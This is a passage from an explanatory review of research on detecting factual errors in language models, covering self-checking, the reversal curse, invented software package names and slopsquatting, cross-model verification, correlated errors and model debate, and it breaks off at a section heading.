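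The method works partly because models make mistakes in lists that they don't make in single answers. Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names on its drafted birthplace lists right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. It had learned many of these birthplaces but failed to use them when writing the list. If a model has never learned a birthplace, asking for it separately won't help. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data.

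Some correct items also disappear. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

### Re-asking the key facts in a text

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, tested a similar check on newer and smaller models. Their program, ConFactCheck, finds the names, dates and numbers in a text. A small model turns each one into a question, and the language model answers it at low temperature without seeing the original text. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the new answer matches the old one. In the paper's example, a text says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The new answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the program flags the years.

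Even when the answers match, the program flags the fact if the model's five most probable tokens had similar probabilities, because the model was unsure. This step raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on one set of questions from 0.66 to 0.73, so not all of the method's success comes from cross-checking.

These scores are AUC-PR values, so the chance level is the share of answers that are wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full method scored higher than SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant on one of three question sets (0.66 against 0.54) and slightly lower on the other two. On the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study, it scored 0.86 against 0.92. The full method took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT, and needed 3.8 model calls on average, compared with 20 samples. But SelfCheckGPT lost little accuracy with only 4 samples in its original test, so much of the speed advantage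 might disappear if SelfCheckGPT used fewer samples here.

Gupta and colleagues also tried three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3. Each cell gives the score, with the chance level in brackets.

| Question set | 3.8B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.71 (0.54) |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.76 (0.64) |
| WebQA | 0.63 (0.49) | 0.62 (0.46) | 0.65 (0.50) |

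They conclude that the method works about equally well at every model size. The scores are similar, but the smallest model (3.8B) made more errors on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, so random guessing would also have scored higher there. On those two datasets, the check did little better than chance for that model.

Choosing the facts carefully made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 8B's score on NQ-Open was 0.73 when the questions were about names, dates and numbers, and 0.72 when they were about random words. The check may therefore depend as much on the model's general knowledge of a subject as on the particular claim.

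The program can also reject an answer because of an error in a side remark. One answer correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but said it was built in 1952, rather than between 1871 and 1888. The program flagged the whole paragraph, which was a useful warning about the date but would have deprived the user of a correct answer to the question.

### Facts that models recall in one direction

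All these checks assume that a model can answer related questions about a fact it has learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models often can't do this when the same fact is asked backwards. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements, some with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and others with the description first. Each of the 30 facts appeared in 30 wordings, with its name and description always in the same order.

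| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

When the researchers reversed the name-first facts, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model failed in the same way.

They also tested facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but the original Llama models had no such training and showed the same pattern. A checker that rejected every answer GPT-4 couldn't reverse would have discarded two-thirds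 of these correct answers.

The cause appears to be the direction of training. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a model that reads from left to right learns to predict each token only from those before it. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains it to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models instead fail to understand that "parent" and "child" are opposites. It found that they do understand this, and that training on both orders largely removed the problem. Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 can reverse a statement that is in its prompt. This is another reason to hide the first answer, since a model that has just read a false claim about someone's mother can reverse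 that too.

Training on more ordinary text doesn't solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say it persists after trillions of training tokens because many facts appear only rarely. They propose training on reversed text as well. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from almost zero to 50% on reversed questions. Even successful training may not produce a single memory that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models store the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some reversal failures remain even in models that fill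 in masked words using the text on both sides.

Newer models still find reversed questions harder than direct ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed at least one of four questions, two direct and two reversed, for 25–33% of the facts. One reversed question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). When the models could choose from a list of options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. Letting them reason before answering also helped, especially with reversed questions.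 Offering options has a drawback for a checker, because the list has to include the answer under test.

### Tom Cruise's mother in both directions

Suppose a small model correctly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, and the checker then asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 failed this question in 2023, and a small model may well fail it too. If the model had invented a mother, it would probably not name Tom Cruise as her son either. The check therefore often fails whether the first answer is true or false.

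Suppose the original question is who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If the model answers Tom Cruise, we check by asking who his mother is, since models recall that direction better. If it wrongly answers Brad Pitt, asking who Pitt's mother is will probably give a name other than Pfeiffer's and expose the mistake.

To compare the two checks, we assume that the first answer is right 30% of the time and that a wrong one passes by luck 2% of the time. We also assume that a right answer passes as often as GPT-4 succeeded in the direction being checked, which was 33% of the time from parent to child and 79% from child to parent.

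| Checking question | Right, if the check succeeds | Right, if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| From mother to son | 88% | 23% |
| From son to mother | 94% | 8% |

A successful check is strong evidence for the answer whether it runs from mother to son or from son to mother. A failed check lowers confidence from 30% to 8% when it runs from son to mother, but only to 23% when it runs from mother to son. A checker should therefore start from the better-known name where possible, and treat a failed question about an obscure name as hardly any evidence against the answer.

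## Software package names that models invent repeatedly

To measure how well a check works, researchers must know which answers are true. Finding out can take a lot of searching when the answers are book titles or relatives, but it is easier for software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. Python programmers publish their packages in a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. A model that writes a program often names packages to install, and a simple script can look up each name.

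Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, checked 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models against the two registries. Half the programming tasks were questions from the forum Stack Overflow. For the other half, Llama 2 70B turned descriptions of popular packages into tasks. Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, so besides reading install commands in the code, the researchers asked the model which packages its code required and, separately, which would help with the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of 10 January 2024.

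The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the recommendations were for packages that didn't exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the 13 open models.

### Model size and rates of invention

Eight of the open models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, but comparing the open models with OpenAI's doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, the two groups had different developers and training, and the researchers compressed the open models to lower precision. Within two families of open models, size had no consistent effect.

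| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer effect of model size among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 invented 48% of its package names at 1.5 billion parameters and 28% at 3 billion. DeepSeek Coder and Gemma 3 improved by similar amounts between their smaller and larger versions. But these percentages give more weight to tasks for which a model listed many names. Averaging the rates for each task instead shrinks the improvement from 18–20 percentage points to 2–6.

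### Ten more runs of the same prompt

Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled 500 prompts that had produced an invented name. They ran each prompt ten more times and counted how often the same name came back. The paper gives the shares for "all ten", "never" and "more than once" (58%), and the other two rows follow by subtraction.

| Runs in which the name returned | Share of invented names | Effect on a sampling check |
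|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43% | Name passes |
| Two to nine | 15% | Depends on the limit |
| One | 3% | Check normally flags the name |
| None | 39% | Check flags the name |

A check based on repeated sampling can easily catch the 39% of invented names that never recurred, because no other sample supports the original answer. The 43% that recurred every time are as consistent as well-learned names, so no such check, including semantic entropy, can reject them without also rejecting well-learned names.

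Suppose a model names 1,000 packages, 200 of which don't exist, and a user keeps only the names that appear in all ten repeats. About 86 invented names would pass. If 640 of the 800 real names also passed (an assumed figure), about 12% of the names kept would be invented, down from 20%. The user would have made ten extra requests per task and lost 160 real packages.

The experiment covered only Python, and its settings may have increased the repetition. In the main tests, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding. The paper gives no separate settings for the repeats. If the repeats also used 0.01 for listing packages, a model that listed them directly from the task would give almost the same list each time.

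Results with greedy decoding suggest that many invented names are a model's first choice. Djire and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1. For two of their eight models, the published rates of invented names are identical under both methods in all four programming languages, which is probably an error. Across the other six, the average rate fell only from 31% with sampling to 25% with greedy decoding.

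### Why package names repeat more than birthdays

A programming task mentions its subject, and package names often combine a subject with a common ending or prefix such as "py", so a model can put together the same invented name every time. A question about an unknown person's birthday usually contains no such clue to a particular date. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports that models tend to build an invented name around a single word from the prompt. In 5–11% of cases, the entire name was a word from the prompt.

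*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Asked for Python packages that work with tools from ECMWF, a European weather centre, the model listed the real packages cffi and iris, but also "ecmwfr", which the paper classes as non-existent. A package of that name exists for the R programming language, so the model may have reproduced a real name for the wrong language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the distinct Python package names that models invented were names of existing JavaScript packages. Such an error comes from something the model has learned, so it is more likely to recur than a random guess.

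The repetition results also give a rough estimate of the error agreement rate. A single repeat gave the same invented name 46–57% of the time, depending on how the 15% were distributed between two and nine returns. Leaving out repeats that gave a correct answer can only raise that share, so the rate is at least 0.46 for these prompts. The rate for evenly guessed birthdays is about 0.003.

### Asking whether the package exists

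A model may repeatedly generate a package name yet classify it as invalid when asked. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked about each one, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own code. CodeLlama 7B was less accurate because it classified most names as valid.

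The researchers then used this ability to correct the models' answers. If a model called one of its packages invalid, it had to answer again without that package, up to five times. The table compares this method with two others. One added the names of five suitable real packages to the prompt, and the other trained the model further on the main experiment's answers that contained no invented names.

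| Share of package names invented | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Model checks its names and retries | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Real packages added to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Checking and retrying helped DeepSeek Coder less than its accuracy at judging names would suggest. One possible reason is that the replacement names were also guesses. Another is that the names a model repeats most may be the ones it wrongly considers valid. Leaving out a doubtful name would avoid replacing it with another guess, but the user would get fewer suggestions.

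Further training was by far the most effective method, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share that DeepSeek Coder solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The researchers did not report HumanEval scores for the other two methods, which leave the models' parameters unchanged.

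Adding real package names to the prompt doesn't reliably reduce invented names in every language. In tests by Djire and colleagues, it lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but for JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models.

### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the different invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. This suggests that asking a second model would expose most of them. But the figure counts each name once, whether it appeared once or hundreds of times.

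Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same prompts. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the package names they gave. Only 104 of the 2,282 different invented names came from all five models, but those 104 accounted for about 42% of all the times a model gave an invented name. Models therefore share their common errors much more than their rare ones. These five models are not small, so the overlap between small models could be higher or lower.

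### Requests for packages that don't exist

In these experiments, the model invented the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) instead put the false name in the request. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for impossible algorithms, and others named something plausible but nonexistent, such as a package, a language feature or a version. The table shows how often the models fabricated content instead of refusing or offering a sound alternative.

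| Model size | Models | Impossible algorithms and requirements | Plausible non-existent things | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising non-existent things. The correlation between size and fabrication about non-existent things was −0.47, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two models from one family, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, fabricated content in 79% and 80% of these cases. The researchers compressed all models up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and ran the larger ones at full precision, so some of the difference between smaller and larger models may come from compression.

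Most fabricated replies gave the user no warning. Across all types of request, 66% presented the code confidently, while 19% warned that what the user wanted might not exist or be possible but supplied code anyway. Most of the rest solved a different problem without saying so. The two oldest 7-billion-parameter models hedged in only 4% of their fabricated replies, compared with 29% for the three models that fabricated least. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on only 67% of a sample of fabricated replies, so these percentages are approximate.

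The models fabricated content for 94% of requests with a correctly spelled, fictional JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those with a misspelled package name, so a general reluctance to refuse unusual requests doesn't explain the fabrication. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the fictional package "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly for loading settings from a file, as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip for it.

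Repeating a request that contains a false package name is a poor check because the model gets the name from the prompt each time. A user could instead describe the task without the name and see whether the model suggests that package, but looking the name up in a package registry is more reliable.

### Looking up the name

A registry lists packages that people have published, so a name invented by a model normally won't be there, even if it appears in all ten repeats. The lookup can be wrong too, but most of its errors are unrelated to the model's, which makes it a better second check than another sample. It doesn't always need a connection, since PyPI's roughly 857,000 names would take up about 13 MB at an average of 15 characters each.

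A Python program imports the package PyYAML as "yaml", so a script that looks for "yaml" in a list of package names may reject correct code. Churilov's earlier versions contained this error and used outdated lists. Correcting these and smaller problems lowered every model's measured rate of invention by about a fifth. Modules that come with a programming language cause similar errors because they don't appear in its package registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting them as invented raised the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points, so the rates in the 2024 study may also be somewhat too high.

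Finding a package's name in a registry doesn't prove that the model's advice is right. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models Dasu and colleagues tested, recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it is for an unrelated machine-learning method. In 18% of the fabricated replies about plausible non-existent things, the code used only real components and the false claim was in a comment or the explanation. A registry lookup would not catch these errors.

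In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that models often make up and publishes harmful code under it, and users who trust the model install it. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, gained a registry entry within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, though others may have been harmless or registered defensively. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

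Slopsquatting removes the main advantage of a registry lookup, because attackers register the names that models invent. Checking against an older copy of the registry gives some protection, since it excludes names that attackers added later, but it also excludes new legitimate packages. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that a list of well-known, trusted packages would be safer than the full registry, although someone would have to keep it up to date.

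Most facts have no equivalent of PyPI for an app to check. An app could store a list of Academy Award winners and check Rod Steiger's name against it, but it can't normally search the government records that contain Adam Kalai's birthday.

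## Comparing answers from different models

An app with no registry to search can still ask a second model the same question. Qwen3-1.7B named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president with such high probability that repeating the question would rarely have revealed the mistake. A model from another developer might well give the correct answer, William Howard Taft. The check depends on the two models making different mistakes, and they may not, because they may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

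### Adding a second model

*SAC3* compares the first model's answers with those of a second model, called the verifier, because some errors persist through both sampling and rewording. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied how much this step can add. They sampled several answers from each model at a high temperature. A separate program scored pairs of answers from 0 to 1 for how strongly one implies the other.

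Let $\bar P_{\text{self}}$ be the average score among the first model's own answers, and $\bar P_{\text{cross}}$ the average score between its answers and the verifier's. The combined suspicion score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,(1-\bar P_{\text{self}}) + \lambda\,(1-\bar P_{\text{cross}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the verifier. Suppose all ten of the first model's answers name Roosevelt, while nine of the verifier's ten name Taft and one names Roosevelt. Then $\bar P_{\text{self}}$ is 1 and $\bar P_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.1. Without the verifier ($\lambda = 0$) the suspicion score is 0, and with equal weights it is 0.45. If nine of the verifier's answers had also named Roosevelt, the score would be only 0.05.

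Xue and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict errors from the pairwise scores, to estimate the best result any method could get from them. When the network was given only one model's samples, the best existing sampling methods came close to its performance, so a better way of comparing the same samples would gain little. Adding the verifier's answers clearly improved the network's performance, and the weighted average above nearly matched it. On TriviaQA, even a verifier weaker than Llama 3 70B helped detect that model's errors.

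To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose calling the verifier only when the first model's samples partly agree. If the samples agree closely, the program accepts the answer, and if they vary widely, the program rejects it. This keeps accuracy high on average, but it lets through consistent errors, which a second model is most needed to catch. If all ten samples name Roosevelt, the program accepts the answer without calling the verifier. It would also accept the 43% of invented package names that came back in all ten repeats in the study by Spracklen and colleagues. A developer who worries mainly about persistent errors could do the reverse and call the verifier when the samples agree, since answers that vary are already suspect.

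Other methods mix models from the start. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models, takes the most common one and computes semantic entropy over the pool. Five answers of "Roosevelt" from one model and five of "Taft" from another have an entropy of 0.69 nats, whereas ten answers of "Roosevelt" have an entropy of zero. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, pick a random model and a random rewording for each sample, so a false claim looks consistent only if it recurs across models and rewordings.

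In the film-cast experiment by Yehuda and colleagues, using two other models to help check answers from a small model, Llama 2 7B, gave an AUROC about 0.05 higher than sampling or the same check run by Llama 2 7B alone.

### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the error agreement rate for more than 60,000 pairs of models. It used answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models.

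| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Average error agreement rate | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have by choosing at random. If two models each get half of the questions right and their error agreement rate is 33%, an answer they agree on is right 75% of the time. At a rate of 60%, it is right only 62.5% of the time, so the second model's agreement adds half as much confidence as it would if errors were random.

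Other things being equal, models from the same company shared more errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, and models of similar size also agreed more. But models from different developers can also make the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option for 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

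On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company did. For two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an error agreement rate 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on HuggingFace. The models may be converging, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Accurate models may also agree because they fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't account for differences in difficulty.

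Multiple choice also raises the rate of matching errors in ways that don't apply to open recall. When two models guess at random among four options and both are wrong, they still pick the same answer a third of the time. If both can rule out the same wrong option, that rises to half. Examiners also write wrong options to look plausible, and every model chooses from the same ones, whereas an open question, such as one about an obscure person's birthday, has no list of options. The 60% and 42% are therefore poor estimates for open questions, though open answers can also coincide, as they did when all five of Churilov's models invented the same package names.

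Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model's answers as the answer key for another. The judging model marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake, so less accurate models appear better than they are. The effect was especially strong for some models from the judge's own company. A verifier in a cross-check will also miss mistakes that it shares with the model it is checking.

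### Predicting which models fail together

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, measures similarity differently. According to Kim and colleagues, its measure corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option. The paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

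It would be useful to predict shared mistakes before testing a pair on questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this from the models' ordinary writing. They collected repeated replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well one model's text helps to compress another's. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance is

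$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

If two replies compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,900 bytes together, their distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. Closely matching replies have a distance near zero, because the second adds almost nothing new. The researchers then scrambled the texts to estimate how much of the distance comes only from how often each character occurs, and subtracted that part.

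Pairs of models with more distant writing tended to share fewer errors across ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between writing distance and shared errors averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 above chance in the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 above chance in the most distant fifth. Writing distance can therefore help with a first selection of models, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

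Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to each question. This isolates what two models have in common beyond the general appeal of a wrong option. But a mistake that appeals to all 38 models would count as chance, even though it would fool a cross-check between any two of them, so the plain error agreement rate is more relevant for fact-checking.

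### Four models on writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) on 3,000 yes/no questions about 300 writing systems. A typical question was whether people write the Adlam script from right to left. The models got between 74.5% and 81.5% right. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions.

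Four models that all get a yes/no question wrong necessarily give the same answer, so the word "same" adds nothing here. The 172 cases show how often the models were all wrong together, but they can't be used to estimate how often four models would invent the same name or date.

The number is still far too large for unrelated errors. The models' error rates were 25.5%, 20.6%, 18.5% and 18.8%. If errors fell on questions at random, all four would be wrong on

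$$3{,}000 \times 0.255 \times 0.206 \times 0.185 \times 0.188 \approx 5$$

questions. Some questions are harder than others, however, and that alone produces joint failures. Suppose the models answered the easy questions perfectly and tossed a coin on the hard ones. About 42% of the questions would have to be hard to produce the observed error rates, and all four models would then be wrong on roughly 80. To reach 172, they would have to be wrong about 65% of the time on a hard third of the questions. On such questions they do worse than a coin, so either something misleads them all or some of the reference answers are wrong.

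Both explanations are plausible. In 75 of the 172 cases, all four models said people used a script for religion, but the reference answer was no. One example is Thaana, the script of the Maldives, which Fukui describes as a script for administration. Fukui attributes these errors to the models all learning from web text that describes unfamiliar scripts mainly as sacred. But people use scripts for more than one purpose, and Fukui concedes that historians could reasonably disagree about this feature. Excluding the religion question leaves 97 unanimous errors.

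These figures also show that all four models could have been right together on at most 74.5% of the questions, the accuracy of the weakest model. At least 7% of their unanimous answers were therefore wrong according to the reference answers. A single model was wrong 19–26% of the time, so asking four may still have helped considerably.

### Thirty estimates from one model

Numerical estimates allow a finer measurement, because two wrong numbers can be close together or far apart. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them small, answered 529 such questions. Most models answered each question about 350 times, and all 15 together gave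 2.51 million answers.

The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. If the true value is 100, an estimate of 1,000 has an error of +1 and an estimate of 10 has an error of −1. They split the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ into three parts:

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, and $c_j$ is its average error on question $j$ minus $\mu$. The model's answers to question $j$ share $\mu$ and $c_j$, but each has its own residual $u_{jk}$.

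Suppose the true value is 100 and a model answers 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the errors are about 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, or a shared error of 2.0 plus residuals of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Averaging on this scale cancels the residuals but not the shared error, so the result is 10,000, which is still 100 times too large. A median or any similar rule also leaves the shared error in place, because adding a constant to every error adds that constant to the result.

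Let $A$ be the variance of $c_j$ across questions and $B$ the average variance of the residuals on a single question. The shared fraction is $\rho = A/(A+B)$, and its median over the 15 models was 0.906. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of answers:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Measured by squared error, $N$ answers with correlated errors are only as accurate as a smaller number of answers with unrelated errors. For 30 answers from one model, whose errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.906, that number is $30/(1+29\times0.906)$, or about 1.1. More answers barely help, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.1.

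Answers from different models were less correlated (0.591) than answers from the same model. Thirty answers, each from a different model, would count as $30/(1+29\times0.591)$, or about 1.7, independent answers. One answer from each of two models counts as 1.26 independent answers, more than any number of answers from a single model. This comparison assumes that the models are equally accurate.

Averaging 30 answers from one model gave a median error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. Averaging would have cut the error by 74–79% if a model's answers to each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low.

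The repeated answers were independent in the sense that their errors had almost no correlation once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question. Sampling varied the answers as intended, but around the wrong value. In tests with four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the group's error by about 1% at most.

All 15 models erred towards a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This tendency explains only about 17% of the variance in the shared part of their errors. Removing it still left a correlation of 0.60–0.69 between two models' average errors on the same questions. Before the adjustment, the correlation was 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different families, so using different families would have added little variety here.

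Some of the shared error may come from faulty reference answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the reference by a factor of about 30 or more. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. Leaving out all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only about 5%, so most of the shared error has other causes.

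A second set of questions, from the Science Olympiad, gave a similar result, with a median reduction of 1.0% for groups of 30. In a third set, 14 of the models guessed the number of objects in a container. The median reduction was 2.1%, but gpt-oss-20b's error fell by 21.7%. The shared fraction was also lower, at 0.763. The figures are imprecise because this set had only 15 questions, but they fit the formula, which predicts that averaging helps most when a model's answers to a question vary widely.

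### From estimates to facts

The figures of 1.1 and 1.7 effective answers describe estimates of quantities and don't apply to recalled facts such as names and dates. Errors in estimates can fall in opposite directions and cancel out when averaged, but a small model that gives 1938 and 1958 as the founding year of Hunan Normal University doesn't get closer to the truth by averaging them to 1948. The shared fraction $\rho$ also differs from the error agreement rate, because two estimates can share most of their error without being equal, whereas the agreement rate measures how often wrong answers match.

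The division into a shared part and a residual also applies here. A model asked the same question repeatedly tends to repeat its default date, just as it repeats an overestimate, so extra samples help only with the part of an error that varies. A second model can also expose some of the first model's consistent errors.

Errors in forecasts need more careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the models work like "a single oracle with noise". But forecasters who make no mistake can also have correlated errors. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, both have an error of −0.5. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. Questions about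 settled facts don't have this problem.

### Letting the models discuss

In a debate between models, each receives the others' answers and may revise its own. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran two rounds of revision in teams of copies of one model. In teams of five, the typical spread of the answers fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

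The shared error stayed where it was. Its standard deviation was 2.64 orders of magnitude before and after the debate.

| Teams of five | Average error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One answer | 2.281 |
| Average of five answers, no debate | 2.251 |
| Average of five answers after debate | 2.233 |

In total, the error fell by 2.1%, which required generating 15 times as much text as a single answer. An error of 2.233 still means being off by a factor of about 170.

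Even this small gain probably didn't come from the discussion. In another run, the researchers asked each copy to revise its answer without seeing any others. Error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 when the copies saw each other's answers, and the difference was within the margin of error. The answers spread further apart when the copies revised alone, so the convergence in the discussion came from seeing the other answers.

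A software fault also meant that in 22.5% of the teams, a copy received a different number from the one its teammate had written. The results barely changed when the researchers left those teams out. The fault was more common in debates between different models and did affect the outcome, so the study can't show whether a mixed team benefits from discussion.

Agreement between models after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because a model may copy another model's answer, just as it may copy its own draft. In a cross-check, each model should therefore answer before it sees any other answer.

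### When a mixed panel helps

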